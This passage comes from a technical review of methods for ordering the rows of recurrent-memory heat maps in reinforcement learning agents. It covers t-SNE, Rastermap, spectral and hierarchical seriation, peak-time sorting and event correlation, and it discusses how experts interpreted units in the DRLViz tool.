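| A and C | 2.52 | 0.98 | 2.52 |
| B and C | 2.63 | 0.73 | 1.93 |

Both treatments bring the mirror images together. But taking absolute values also turns B into a constant 0.8 and C into a constant 0.5, so the flag unit and the alternating unit both look like A. At a width of 1, the neighbour probability of A for B rises from 0.03 to 0.47.

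Taking absolute values changes the row order substantially. With signs, the order with the smallest total distance between adjacent rows is A, C, D, E, B, which puts the constant unit and the flag unit at opposite ends. With absolute values, it is A, B, C, E, D. This is the same as the ACTIVATION order, so comparing units adds nothing to the simplest score here.

Discarding signs loses information about real units too. One of the experts who tried DRLViz found a unit that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange for the rest of the episode. If the two colours were equally strong, this switch would almost disappear in absolute values. Jaunet and colleagues' reason for keeping signs in the heat map's colours therefore also applies to the ordering.

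The handwriting study's rule, to flip units that are mostly negative, is better but unreliable for flag units. B is negative for three steps and positive for three, so the rule does not determine its sign. In a longer episode, whether the rule flipped B would depend on how early the item appeared. Using the smaller of the two distances for each pair, as in the last column, avoids having to choose a sign. These distances can go directly into t-SNE or any other method that takes distances as input.

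### What can change the order

Running t-SNE again on the same episode can produce a different row order. The divergence has many local minima, arrangements that no small move improves, and the starting positions affect which one the program reaches. *Optimal Transport Meets t-SNE* (2026) tested this on two-dimensional plots of biological cells. With random starts, the main clusters remained recognizable across three seeds, but their positions relative to one another changed. Starts based on principal components or on a spectral method reproduced their layouts exactly, provided the program added no random jitter. Averaged over seven datasets, the choice of start changed each of the four quality scores by at most about 0.0065, so a good score is not evidence that a second run would arrange the groups in the same way.

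A more informative initialization can also improve the result. *Statistical embedding* (2021) summarizes experiments by Kobak and Linderman in which t-SNE preserved large-scale structure poorly when initialized randomly. Starting from principal components, it preserved this structure as well as UMAP, a related method that was also given an informative initialization.

The problem is probably worse on a line than on a plane. A badly placed unit on a plane can move around a group of dissimilar units, but on a line it has to pass through them while they repel it. The attraction between similar units also weakens with distance. The factor (y_i - y_j) / (1 + (y_i - y_j)²) is 0.5 when two units are 1 apart and about 0.1 when they are 10 apart, so two similar units that start at opposite ends may stay there. *Inferring Local Structure from Pairwise Correlations* (2023), which uses t-SNE to arrange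 variables by their correlations, notes that a low divergence is easier to reach with more dimensions.

The usual countermeasure is early exaggeration, described in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (2017). The program multiplies all the p_ij by a number such as 4 during the first iterations. This strengthens the attraction, so similar units can gather before the arrangement settles.

Calder and colleagues studied one-dimensional arrangements of data that already lie along a line, in the limit of very many points with only close neighbours. They proved that there is one smooth best arrangement, apart from shifts and mirror images, but that cutting it and pulling the two pieces apart does not raise the divergence in the limit. Infinitely many broken arrangements are therefore equally good, whatever the starting positions. The team also found such breaks in numerical experiments. A gap alone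 leaves the row order unchanged, but by the same reasoning the pieces could also swap places or be reversed, which would change it. A memory of 128 units is far from this limit, so the theorem doesn't predict how often breaks will occur there.

A simulation with a known correct order shows the same kind of error. Stringer, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared Rastermap, their method for ordering recorded neurons, with t-SNE. They simulated 6,000 neurons in five groups, shuffled them, and had each method try to restore the order. t-SNE typically split the groups and placed the pieces far apart, even though it started from the first principal component. The quality of its orderings also varied more than Rastermap's across 20 random seeds, with the starting positions held fixed.

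The ordering also depends on the perplexity. At a low value, only a unit's closest matches count, so a group of forty similar units can break into fragments in no particular order. At a high value, the neighbourhood includes units that are only roughly alike, so a pair of flag units can merge into a larger group.

The direction of the finished order is arbitrary, because the q_ij depend only on the distances between units and reversing the order leaves the divergence unchanged. The top row therefore has no special meaning, unlike in a score ordering. A large gap between two groups does not show that they are very different, because t-SNE constrains distant points much more weakly than close ones (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). Adjacent rows can also be dissimilar, because every group has to border another. A narrow strip beside the heat map showing the distance between each row and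 the next would reveal these borders.

*The Tree-SNE Tree Exists* (2025) suggests that structure that persists across several random starts is likely trustworthy. A researcher could order an agent's units twenty times and count how often each pair lands within a few rows of each other. Pairs that nearly always do are safe to discuss as a group. To repeat an ordering exactly, the researcher also needs to record the perplexity and the starting positions, both of which are missing from the description of the DRLViz ordering.

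### Trees, eigenvectors and principal components

Several older methods also put similar units next to each other, and most of them need no random start. 128 units have only 8,128 pairwise distances, so a laptop can run any of these methods quickly. The choice between them depends mainly on what each one optimizes.

Hierarchical clustering repeatedly merges the two closest groups until a single tree contains every unit. The tree does not determine the row order, because the two branches can swap sides at each join. With 128 units there are 127 joins, and so 2¹²⁷ possible orders. Optimal leaf ordering is an exact method for finding the one with the smallest total distance between adjacent rows. Its running time grows with the third or fourth power of the number of units, depending on the algorithm.

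For the five units with signs, the tree joins D and E first, then adds C, B and A. The best leaf order is again A, C, D, E, B. The method gives the same result every time, apart from ties and direction, and the tree can be drawn beside the heat map to show how similar the groups are. Its main weakness is that it never undoes a merge, so a poor early merge limits the possible orders.

Spectral seriation starts from a similarity w_ij for each pair of units and finds the positions that minimize

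Σ w_ij (y_i - y_j)²

while keeping the average position at zero and the overall spread fixed. Without these two conditions, placing every unit at the same point would be the best solution. The answer is an eigenvector of a matrix built from the similarities, the one with the second-smallest eigenvalue. For 128 units, the work is on the order of 128³, or about 2 million operations. If a perfect order exists, in the sense that similarity never increases as units get further apart, this method recovers it, apart from ties and direction. It works less well when the memory consists of nearly unrelated groups. The eigenvector then mainly separates the groups and reveals little about the order within them.

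The simplest method is to sort the units by their weight in the first principal component. This order reflects the strongest shared pattern in the memory and ignores the others. Units unrelated to that pattern have weights near zero, so they end up together in the middle even if they have nothing in common. Mirror-image units go to opposite ends unless the researcher aligns their signs first. The first component is more useful as a starting point for t-SNE than as a final order.

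### Rastermap

Rastermap was designed to improve on one-dimensional t-SNE, which preserves large-scale order poorly and tends to get stuck in local optima. Stringer and colleagues built it for recordings of up to tens of thousands of neurons, which it first groups into about 100 clusters. It can skip this step when there are fewer than about 200 neurons, so it could order the units of a 128-unit agent directly.

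The program first rescales each time course to an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. It then computes how similar two time courses are when one may lag behind the other:

S_ij = the largest value of (1/T) Σ c_i(t - τ) c_j(t), for lags τ from 0 to a chosen maximum

Here c_i is the rescaled time course of unit i and T is the number of steps. S_ij is high if unit j repeats the pattern of unit i at the same time or a little later. For example, a unit that responds when a medical kit comes into view would count as similar to one that responds three steps later, although their values at any one step might differ.

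Rastermap next searches for the order in which the matrix S best matches a target matrix M, measured by the sum of M_ij S_ij. The target combines two patterns:

M = (1 - w) M_global + w M_local

With positions x_i = i/N, the global pattern is -log(|x_i - x_j| + 0.001). For 100 clusters it falls slowly, from about 4.5 for neighbours to 2.3 for clusters ten places apart and almost zero for those at opposite ends. The local pattern is about 400 times smaller for clusters two places apart than for immediate neighbours, so it rewards only immediate neighbours. The user sets the weight w according to whether broad groups or short sequences matter more. The program keeps only the half of M in which i comes before j, so units that are active earlier tend to come first. When lags are allowed, this gives the order a meaningful direction, unlike a t-SNE order, whose direction is arbitrary.

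The search starts from the order given by the first principal component and tries moving each cluster to every other position. If no single move helps, it tries moving two neighbouring clusters together, then three, and so on. Moving whole blocks helps it escape arrangements where t-SNE might get stuck. Sorting takes under 10 seconds for 100 clusters and one to two minutes for 200.

In the simulation, Rastermap put more triplets of neurons in the correct order than t-SNE, UMAP, spectral embedding, hierarchical clustering or principal components in three of the five groups, and roughly tied with t-SNE and UMAP in the other two. But two of those three groups fire in sequence and the third has a power-law structure, and Rastermap's target matrix has both features built in. The hierarchical clustering, as Stringer and colleagues describe it, also had no leaf-ordering step. The result is good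 evidence for using Rastermap on brain recordings, but it does not show which method is best for a small GRU.

Before using Rastermap on an agent, the researcher should align the signs of mirror-image units and remove units that are nearly constant. Rastermap's similarity measure keeps signs, so it would otherwise treat mirror-image units as opposites. Its rescaling would also make a unit that fluctuates by 0.004 look as active as a flag unit that switches from -0.8 to 0.8, and would divide by zero for a constant unit like A.

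When the similarity between units depends on two independent quantities, no ordering along a line can keep all similar units close together. Stringer and colleagues simulated 30,000 neurons that each responded to a place on a two-dimensional surface. Both Rastermap and t-SNE arranged them along a curve that wound back and forth to fill the surface, so neurons for neighbouring places could end up many rows apart. The units of an agent that stores its location in a maze may have the same problem. A two-dimensional map shows their similarity better, but it cannot serve as the row order of a heat map.

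### Orderings applied to reinforcement learning agents

Stringer and colleagues also applied Rastermap to four agents trained to play Atari games. For each game, they recorded ten episodes, joined them end to end and sorted the units from all layers together. In Pong, the order separated units active while the ball moved right from those active while it moved left. In the driving game Enduro, different groups of units were active by day, at night, in fog and on ice. These agents had no recurrent memory and received the last four frames at once, so the patterns reflect only what was on the screen in those frames.

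Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, used Rastermap to order the units of a recurrent agent trained with proximal policy optimization. The agent moves along a simulated track and must stop in a reward zone near the middle. On half the trials nothing marks the zone, so the agent has to work out its own location by adding up its speed over time. Hawes and Nolan averaged each unit's activity over trials before ordering the rows, and displayed each unit's weights in the principal components alongside.

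Many of the units that contributed to the first two components ramped up or down with distance from the reward zone, with different slopes and starting points. A smooth family of ramps suits a one-dimensional order well because the track has one dimension. But Hawes and Nolan also found that units with similar activity could differ markedly in their effect on the agent's behaviour, so adjacent rows in a similarity ordering are not interchangeable, even when they look the same.

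Averaging over trials works on a track because every trial passes through the same places. For a navigation task, *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) averages each recurrent unit's activity by the agent's location over 100 episodes, then clusters the resulting maps. Units count as similar if they are active in the same places, even if the agent visited those places at different times. The k-items agent faces new walls and objects in every episode, so neither kind of average would transfer directly. Joining episodes end to end, as with the Atari agents, would still work and would make the order depend less on any single episode.

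Sorting makes even unrelated time courses look more organized, so an order computed from a set of data should not be used as evidence about those data. *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics*, a study of brain recordings, used Rastermap only to arrange its heat maps and ran all its statistics on the unsorted recordings. A researcher studying an agent could do the same, or could compute the order from some episodes and check whether the activity of units in each group still varies together in others.

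### Grouping units by their response to inputs

All the methods so far can place two units together without giving any indication of what they have in common. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid this in RNNVis, a display tool for networks that process text. They describe each unit by its expected response to each word, which they estimate as

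response of unit i to word w = average of h_(t,i) - h_(t-1,i) over all steps t at which w is the input

For an LSTM, the cell state is used instead of h. The result is a table of words and units. Spectral co-clustering then groups the words and the units at the same time, pairing each group of units with the words it responds to most. For example, one group of units might be paired with a group of mostly prepositions.

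Ming and colleagues first tried placing the units with two-dimensional t-SNE and drawing links to the words. They dropped this design because the links hid the details when there were many units or words. Their tool, RNNVis, instead draws each group of units as a block of small squares and can display up to 20 groups with 2,000 units in total. It doesn't order the units continuously from top to bottom, but a researcher could build a heat map by stacking the groups and sorting the units within each.

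The method needs inputs that recur, because each average is taken over many steps with the same word. An agent that navigates a 3D game almost never receives exactly the same image twice. Applying the method to such an agent would require labels that many images share, such as "a medical kit has just come into view". The derived metrics in DRLViz already provide such labels.

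## Ordering units by timing and by events

Sorting units by when they are active gives a heat map that a viewer can read directly, with early units at the top and late ones at the bottom. Another option is to sort units by how strongly they respond to a labelled event, such as a medical kit coming into view, with the strongest responses first. Both orders relate the rows to what happened in the episode, but both can produce convincing patterns by chance.

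### Sorting by the time of the peak

Neuroscientists often sort recorded neurons by the moment at which each is most active. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, did the same with agents that had 128 recurrent units. Some agents judged which of two stimuli lasted longer. Others saw a stimulus on the left or right, waited through an empty delay and had to choose the opposite side. Lin and colleagues averaged each unit's activity over many episodes, drew each average as a row coloured from its own minimum to its own maximum, and sorted the rows by the step at which the average peaked. The peaks formed a diagonal band across the whole delay, with more of them near the beginning.

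The step at which a unit peaks depends on its sign, which is arbitrary. Among the five invented units, B first reaches its highest value at step 4, but its mirror image does so at step 1. Sorting units by when they change most from one step to the next avoids this problem, because flipping a unit's sign doesn't alter the size of its changes. B and its mirror image both change most between steps 3 and 4. A and D never change, so they belong in a separate group.

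Units can also be ordered by the time of their first clear change in activity. *Simultaneous two- and three-photon multiplane imaging across cortical layers* (2026) applies this to neurons in freely moving mice. The baseline is a neuron's average activity between 20 and 10 seconds before an event, such as eating. The neuron's onset is the first time its activity stays more than three standard deviations above the baseline for over half a second. A neuron that never does so has no onset. For an agent's units, the rule should count falls as well as rises.

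All of these methods give each unit a single time, although a unit may be active more than once. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) notes that peak-sorted averages make responses look single-peaked even when individual conditions show several peaks. A unit that responds to all four pickups in the k-items task would get one place in the order, set by its largest response.

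### Diagonals in noise

Sorting the rows of a heat map by when each unit reaches its highest value produces a bright diagonal even if the data are only noise. Suppose 128 units produce independent random values for 525 steps. Each unit still has a highest value, and sorting places these values along a diagonal, on average about four columns apart from one row to the next. If each row is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the cells on the diagonal equal 1 and the others average about 0.5.

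Slowly changing values make the effect stronger. The values just before and after a peak are then high as well, so the line widens into a band like the one a real sequence would produce. Slow drift also makes peaks more common near the start and end of the episode. In a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a random step, about 41% of peaks fall in the first or last tenth of the episode.

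A ridge-to-background ratio measures how much a band stands out by dividing the average activity in a strip along the diagonal by the average activity elsewhere. In the noise example, a strip five cells wide has one cell at 1 and four at about 0.5 in each row, which gives a ratio of 1.2. A ratio above 1 is therefore no evidence of a sequence, so the researcher has to compare it with the ratio for shuffled data sorted the same way. *Visual cue-related activity of cells in the medial entorhinal cortex during navigation* (2020) makes this comparison for 100 neurons that respond near landmarks, sorted by where they fire relative to each landmark. The ratio was 1.8 for the real recordings and 1.2 for the shuffled ones.

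### Sorting on some episodes and displaying others

The more direct remedy is to compute the order from one set of episodes and apply it to another. If the peaks were noise, their positions in the second set would be unrelated to the order, and the diagonal would disappear.

In *Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum*, Akhlaghpour, Wiskerke and colleagues (2016) recorded 105 neurons from nine rats that had to remember the position of a lever for 1, 5 or 10 seconds. They sorted the neurons by peak time in the 10-second trials and kept the same order for the shorter trials. The sequence was still visible, and the peak times in the 5-second and 10-second trials were strongly correlated.

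They then shifted each neuron's activity by a random amount relative to the events of the task and repeated the analysis. Sorting the shifted data by its own peaks still yields a diagonal, for the same reason as with noise. But the 1-second and 5-second trials, which were not used for the sorting, showed no sequence, and the correlation between peak times was no longer significant (p = 0.29).

When all trials are of one kind, the researcher can sort the units using half of them and plot the other half. Zhang and Zador (2023) plot neurons' average activity on odd trials in the order of their peaks on even trials. Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025), in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, also used split halves to sort neurons in mice that ran along a virtual track with a hidden reward. They then moved the reward and found a group of neurons that kept their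 firing order relative to its new location. Running an agent for another twenty episodes is easy, so there is little reason to sort its units using the same episodes that are displayed.

An order that fails to carry over may reflect a real difference between conditions rather than noise. Lin and colleagues sorted units by their peaks in trials with a stimulus on the left and displayed trials with a stimulus on the right in the same order. When the agent had to remember the side, the units peaked in a different order, and most units' average time courses on the two kinds of trial were negatively correlated. In a version of the task where the correct choice was always left, the order carried over almost unchanged. The change of order therefore reflected what the agent was remembering. A researcher can rule out noise by sorting the units on half of the left trials and checking that the order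 carries over to the other half.

A repeatable sequence can also appear in an agent that has not learned to keep time. Lin and colleagues found that almost all units in untrained networks met the usual criteria for "time cells", neurons that are reliably active at particular moments. A network that starts each episode from the same hidden state and receives the same inputs goes through the same values every time, whatever its weights. An untrained copy of the agent is therefore a useful second control. In Lin and colleagues' tests, units that ramped steadily up or down appeared only after training.

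### Ordering by correlation with an event

One of the experts who tested DRLViz suggested reordering the memory by the derived metrics, for example by how units respond when an item comes into view. Jaunet and colleagues report the suggestion but give no formula. A simple choice is the correlation between a unit's activity over time and a metric m_t that is 1 when the item is in view and 0 otherwise. Taking the absolute value keeps the unit's arbitrary sign from affecting the order.

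This score is closely related to SIMILAR. If the item is in view for k of the episode's n steps, the covariance of the unit and the metric is

(k/n) × (mean in view - mean over episode)

The metric's standard deviation is √((k/n)(1 - k/n)). Dividing the covariance by this and by the unit's standard deviation s_i, and taking the absolute value, gives

|r_i| = √(k/(n - k)) × SIMILAR(i) / s_i

The square root is the same for every unit, so event ordering sorts the rows by SIMILAR divided by the unit's standard deviation. In the five-unit example, the item is in view for three of the six steps and the square root equals 1. The last column of the table uses a different metric, which is 1 only at step 4, when the item first appears.

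| Unit | SIMILAR | Standard deviation | Correlation with "in view" | Correlation with "just appeared" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| E | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 1.0 |

E overtakes C because most of C's variation is unrelated to the item. The division also hides the size of a unit's response. A unit that rises by only 0.001 whenever the item is in view, and is otherwise constant, has a correlation of 1.0, the same as B. Showing each unit's standard deviation beside its row would help the viewer spot such units.

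The choice of metric matters just as much. Ordering by "in view" puts B first because B holds its value, while ordering by "just appeared" puts E first because E responds for a single step. DRLViz marks a pickup only at the step when it happens, and this marker correlates weakly with a flag unit. Suppose a unit switches from -0.8 to 0.8 when the agent collects the green armour at step 200 of 525, and keeps that value to the end. Its correlation is only 0.03 with the pickup marker, but 1.0 with a metric that stays at 1 after the pickup. To find flag units, a researcher should therefore first convert each momentary marker into a lasting one, such as "green armour collected so far".

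### Why high correlations can mislead

A correlation over 525 steps is weaker evidence than one over 525 independent samples, because a unit's value usually resembles its value one step earlier and an item in view usually stays in view for a while. *Response outcome gates the effect of spontaneous cortical state fluctuations* (2023) explains that two randomly fluctuating signals will generally be correlated in a recording, even if they are unrelated, unless the recording contains enough independent samples of each.

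A standard approximation shows how large the effect is. If the correlation between values d steps apart is a^d for one signal and b^d for the other, n steps are worth about

n × (1 - ab) / (1 + ab)

independent samples. With a and b both equal to 0.99, an episode of 525 steps is worth only about five. Chance correlations between unrelated signals then have a typical size of about 0.4, compared with 0.04 if the steps were independent.

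*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (2018) showed that neurons simulated as random walks could pass a standard neuroscience test for representing the value of an action. They passed because the test assumed that trials were independent, while both the neuron's activity and the estimated value drifted slowly over the trials. More neurons passed when the drift was stronger.

An agent's memory may contain a unit that rises evenly throughout an episode. Such a unit has a correlation of 0.87 with any metric that switches once, halfway through. It would rank near the top for the metric "green armour collected so far" even if it only tracked time. Pooling episodes in which the pickup happens at very different steps lowers this correlation, but not to zero, because later steps are still more likely to follow the pickup.

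The number of comparisons adds to the problem. DRLViz lists six kinds of derived metric, so a memory of 128 units gives at least 768 unit-metric pairs. Even if no unit were related to any metric, a correctly calibrated test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 38 of them. *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training* (2019) addresses this by shuffling the behavioural data across trials 1,000 times and comparing the number of correlated neurons in the real data with the numbers in the shuffled data. Shuffling an agent's individual steps would not work because it would destroy the slow changes that cause the false correlations.

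A better comparison keeps both time courses intact and breaks only the link between them. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) does this for the side on which a stimulus appears, by generating artificial sessions with the same statistics as the real ones. For an agent, the researcher can pair the unit activity from one episode with the metric from another. The twenty episodes that Jaunet and colleagues recorded for their expert tests would give 380 mismatched pairs, with the longer episode in each pair cut to the length of the shorter.

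For each mismatched pair, the researcher records the highest correlation of any unit. The top unit in the real ordering is worth examining if its correlation exceeds nearly all of these maxima. Using the maximum accounts for the greater chance of a high correlation when there are more units. A unit that only tracks time can also be identified, because it will score well in the mismatched pairs too.

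### Aligning episodes on an event

In the k-items task, the agent may collect the green armour at step 40 in one episode and at step 210 in the next. Averaging the two episodes step by step would blur any response to the pickup. As future work, Jaunet and colleagues propose aligning episodes on an event of interest. They expect this alignment to make the metrics more compact and to help users compare behaviour before and after the event.

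Activity can be aligned to an event by cutting the same window around it from every episode, for example from 20 steps before to 30 steps after, and averaging the windows for each unit. The rows can then be sorted by peak or onset time relative to the event. The mouse imaging study of 2026 also averaged windows around the same number of randomly chosen moments. In an agent, this control would show how much of the pattern appears without the event. Units can also be sorted before the averaging. Stringer and colleagues sorted neurons with Rastermap on a whole recording, then averaged their activity around a cue.

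Windows overlap when events are frequent. The health gathering agent needs a medical kit about every 24 steps, so a window of 20 steps on each side of a pickup will often contain more than one pickup. The green armour in the k-items task avoids this overlap, but it gives at most one window per episode.

A sequence around an event may also have a simpler cause. As the agent approaches an item, the item grows in the image, and units that respond to different sizes will peak one after another. Akhlaghpour and colleagues faced a similar problem because their rats moved during the delay. They predicted each neuron's activity from the rat's position, head direction and speed. Adding the time since the delay began significantly improved the prediction for 84 of the 105 neurons. For an agent, the same test would predict each unit's activity from the item's distance and angle, then check whether adding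 the number of steps until the pickup improves the prediction.

The choice of event determines which units line up. Sosa and colleagues found that about 21% of location-sensitive neurons kept firing at the same place on the track when the reward moved within one environment. A smaller group, about 16% on average across all the moves, shifted its firing with the reward. Aligning the data on the reward lines up the second group's activity and scatters the first's. Similarly, a unit that looks unresponsive around pickups may be precisely tied to another event, such as reaching a dead end.

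### Comparing runs of different speed in DynamicsExplorer

Aligning runs on one event matches them only at that moment, and if one run is faster, they can be out of step before and after it. DynamicsExplorer, the tool that He and colleagues built for the robot with the tilting maze, stretches time to match runs more closely. The robot learns in a simulation and must later cope with a real maze whose friction is unknown, so they wanted to compare how the ball moved and what the 256-unit LSTM did at different friction values.

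The user first selects runs from an overview that groups similar ball paths and shows each group's friction, path length and number of frames. The chosen run appears as a heat map, aligned with small drawings of the ball and the maze's tilt. The heat map's rows are the principal components described earlier, in order of the variance they explain. This order is the same in every run because He and colleagues compute the components from all runs together. The user can select an interval and mark individual rows for a search.

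To compare two runs, the tool uses dynamic time warping, which may match one frame of a run with several frames of the other. Let p_i and q_j be the ball's positions at frame i of the first run and frame j of the second. The program fills a table of costs:

D_(i,j) = dist(p_i, q_j) + min(D_(i-1,j-1), D_(i-1,j), D_(i,j-1))

Each entry is the lowest total distance for matching the two runs up to those two frames. Tracing the lowest entries back from the last one gives the matching. For example, B and a copy of B that switches one step later have a warped distance of zero and a plain distance of 1.6. The tool then subtracts the matched hidden states and displays the differences as a second heat map.

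The user can align the runs by either the ball's position or the hidden states. The ball's position is safer for comparing hidden states, because warping the runs to make their hidden states match will hide some of the differences. Even when runs are aligned by the ball's position, a remaining difference may reflect only elapsed time. Lin and colleagues found that the activity of most units in their agents did not stretch to fit stimuli of different lengths, so warping would misalign such units.

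The search for a pattern in other runs uses a variant called SUBDTW. It lets a match start at any frame of the target run without penalizing the frames before it, and accepts every match whose total distance is below a user-set threshold. The closest matches appear first.

He and colleagues present two use cases. In the first, the ball sometimes rolled past a gate that it should have entered, mostly when friction was low and when it started at the top right. The expert who developed the agent had expected the starting position not to matter. Training with the ball always starting there removed the problem in 300 more steps, compared with about 10,000 when it started from random positions.

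In the second use case, He and colleagues compared the hidden states from a run before this extra training with those from a run after it, at the same friction and starting position. The hidden states were very similar until just before the ball overshot, when several components diverged. They then searched for the pattern in these components, and the six closest matches all came from the original agent and had an overshoot at the same gate. They conclude that the pattern contributed to the failure. The search shows a strong association, but similar ball movements would produce similar hidden states anyway, and the six matches don't show how often the ball overshot without the pattern.

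Next, the researchers took a longer stretch in which the agent repeated one tilt and narrowed it to the last four frames. Searching with a single component found stretches with the same actions but at very different places in the maze. They compared one of these matches with the original and picked out the two components that differed most. Searching with both components found eight stretches with the same actions and the same ball location. Both components also contributed strongly to the chosen tilt.

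This result follows partly from the method, because the two components were the ones that separated the two locations. But the eight matches came from a search over all the runs, so they suggest that the combination is specific to that part of the maze. He and colleagues could not extend the finding to the whole maze, and they note that the user still has to notice a pattern before searching for it.

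### Carrying an order to the next episode

DRLViz has no elastic matching, but by default it keeps the current row order when the user opens another episode. The user can therefore do the check described above by sorting one episode and looking for the same pattern in the next. Re-sorting each episode by its own peaks would produce a new diagonal every time.

How well a timing order carries over from one episode to another depends on the task. In k-items, the agent must collect the items in a fixed sequence, so units that respond to pickups should keep their relative order even when the pickups happen at different steps. Their diagonal would bend but stay continuous. Units that respond to seeing an item for the first time may change order, because the agent may pass the blue sphere before or after the green armour. Episodes that end early also lose the lower part of the diagonal, just as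 only neurons with early peaks could take part in the sequence in the rats' 1-second trials. The rank correlation between units' peak times in two episodes would measure how well their orders agree. Akhlaghpour and colleagues used this measure for trials of different lengths.

A fixed order also lets the user follow a single unit, such as the one that turned from blue to orange when the green armour came into view. The expert who found this unit initially thought it showed that the agent had seen the green armour. In another episode the unit began grey, and the replay showed that no armour was in view then, whereas the first episode had started with the red armour in view. In a third episode, which started with the green armour in view, the unit was orange throughout. The expert concluded that the unit recorded whether the agent had seen either armour, and also whether it had collected the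 green one.

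## What experts and reviewers made of the orderings

Jaunet and colleagues had three researchers try DRLViz, all with experience building deep reinforcement learning agents. One was the expert who followed the armour unit through three episodes. Sorting the rows helped the experts find several units that looked like flags, but one expert found the orderings hard to understand, and another did not see how the projection ordering helps. Nobody checked the experts' interpretations against a known answer, so the study is better evidence about how people use the orderings than about what the agent stores.

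### What each expert found

Each session began with a ten-minute demonstration on the health gathering task. The expert then spent 35 minutes exploring recordings of the k-items agent, which has 128 units. Jaunet writes in his thesis that the experts thought aloud as they worked. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire with open questions, such as which part of the tool was least useful, and discussed their answers. Each session took about an hour.

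Expert 1 had designed the agent and the task. He selected the interval from just after the agent collected the health pack, the third of the four items, until it collected the blue sphere, and sorted the units by CHANGE. While replaying the interval, he noticed two units with similar time courses. They had turned blue four steps before the agent collected the health pack, stayed blue throughout the interval and were grey for the rest of the episode. He called them flags and suggested they record that the agent has the health pack and should now look for the blue sphere.

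The timing does not quite fit this reading, because the units turn blue four steps before the pickup. The agent was probably close to the health pack by then, so the units may have responded to the pack appearing large in the image and then held their value. An episode in which the agent approaches the pack but turns away would help settle this. If the units turn blue there too, they do not record the pickup itself.

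It is also unclear how much CHANGE helped. The two units switched about five steps before the selected interval began and stayed blue within it, so CHANGE should have ranked them near the bottom unless their values varied a lot within the blue range. Expert 1 may simply have spotted them during the replay, since all 128 rows fit on the screen. Jaunet and colleagues do not report the rank of any unit that the experts found.

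Expert 2 first sorted the units with STABLE. He picked out one that became active when the agent first saw the health pack and stayed active until the agent had collected both the red armour and the health pack. He interpreted it as a flag for having seen the health pack. "Seen but not yet collected" is a closer description, since the unit switches off once the agent has both items.

This unit seems to conflict with the experts' conclusion that the agent works on one item at a time and stores only which items it has collected, not the positions of all the items it has seen. If Expert 2 was right, the agent kept a record of the third item while it still had to collect the second. Both claims can be true only if the unit records that the agent has seen a health pack but not where. Comparing how quickly the agent reaches the health pack when it has and has not seen it earlier, starting from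 similar distances, could test this.

Expert 2's other evidence for the one-item-at-a-time idea came from an episode in which the agent passed the blue sphere before collecting the red armour. The saliency map did not highlight the sphere, and he saw no change in the heat map. When the agent met the sphere again after collecting the first three items, the saliency map highlighted it and the memory changed. Expert 2 at first thought the agent had not perceived the sphere, but later concluded that it had deliberately ignored it. The saliency map supports either reading. The lack of a visible change in the heat map is weaker evidence, because a few of the 128 units could have changed without his noticing. Comparing each unit's average before the sighting with its average during it would show whether any did.

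Expert 3 started from the two-dimensional t-SNE plot of time steps. He drew a loop around one cluster, which turned out to be a continuous stretch from the start of the episode until the green armour came into view. He then sorted the units by STABLE over this stretch and found the armour unit. He revised his interpretation of it after looking at other episodes.

A simpler interpretation than his final one fits the same episodes. The unit could be grey when the agent has seen no armour, blue when it has seen only the red armour, and orange once it has seen the green armour. This would also explain why the unit stayed orange when the red armour was in view after the pickup. One could test this with an episode in which the agent sees the green armour and then the red armour before collecting either. If the unit stays orange, there is no need to assume it records the pickup.

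Expert 1 made one of the study's more striking observations without using an ordering. On the chart of action probabilities, he noticed that the agent had turned right for almost 15 steps in a row. The replay showed it turning around in a dead end, then later returning to the same dead end and turning around again. He concluded that its memory did not contain the dead end. The agent could also have stored the dead end without having learned to avoid it, and its path alone is not enough to tell which happened.

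### What they thought of the orderings

The experts said reordering was effective for finding the units they wanted to see. Experts 2 and 3 used STABLE, while Expert 1 preferred CHANGE because he thought the units it highlights carry information about the selected interval. None of the reported findings came from ACTIVATION, SIMILAR or the projection ordering, although Jaunet and colleagues relied on ACTIVATION and SIMILAR in their own examples.

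Experts 2 and 3 seem to have been somewhat confused about the orderings. They said they used STABLE because it highlights units that are "different from the rest" and should correspond to the interval, but that describes SIMILAR much better. The name SIMILAR suggests the opposite, and they might have used that ordering if it had been called "different during the interval".

Expert 2 said it was hard to understand how the criteria worked, "especially the projection". Expert 3 commented that he "doesn't fully understand how the projections re-ordering methods are helpful". He suggested sorting the units by the derived metrics instead, which would at least give the top row a meaning in terms of the game.

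All three experts criticised the zoom, which lets the user select a band of rows and enlarge it. They found it unintuitive and tended to lose sight of the units they wanted to follow. This matters for the orderings because the user sorts the rows to zoom in on those at the top. Expert 1 also thought zooming was less useful for 128 units than it would be for 512. He proposed enlarging both directions together so that cells stay square, and Expert 3 wanted to zoom in on time as well.

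The three experts were generally positive about the tool. Experts 1 and 2 called it "easy to use". Expert 3 felt "overwhelmed at first" but soon got used to it, and he liked being able to drag the derived metrics onto the heat map. However, all three rated the t-SNE plot of time steps as the most useful view, and each used it as a starting point for at least one episode.

### Why time steps may be easier to read than units

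Of the orderings in DRLViz, the experts least understood the one made with t-SNE, but their favorite view also uses t-SNE. t-SNE is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem. The experts' different reactions probably depend on what each point represents and how easily a person can check it.

Each dot in the plot of time steps represents one moment, and the matching video frame shows what the agent saw then. The user can find out what a cluster means by replaying its steps, as Expert 3 did. Each row in the projection ordering represents one unit over as many as 525 steps, so no single image shows what the unit does. The user has to compare the row's colours with the video at many moments, then do the same for neighbouring rows to find out what the units have in common.

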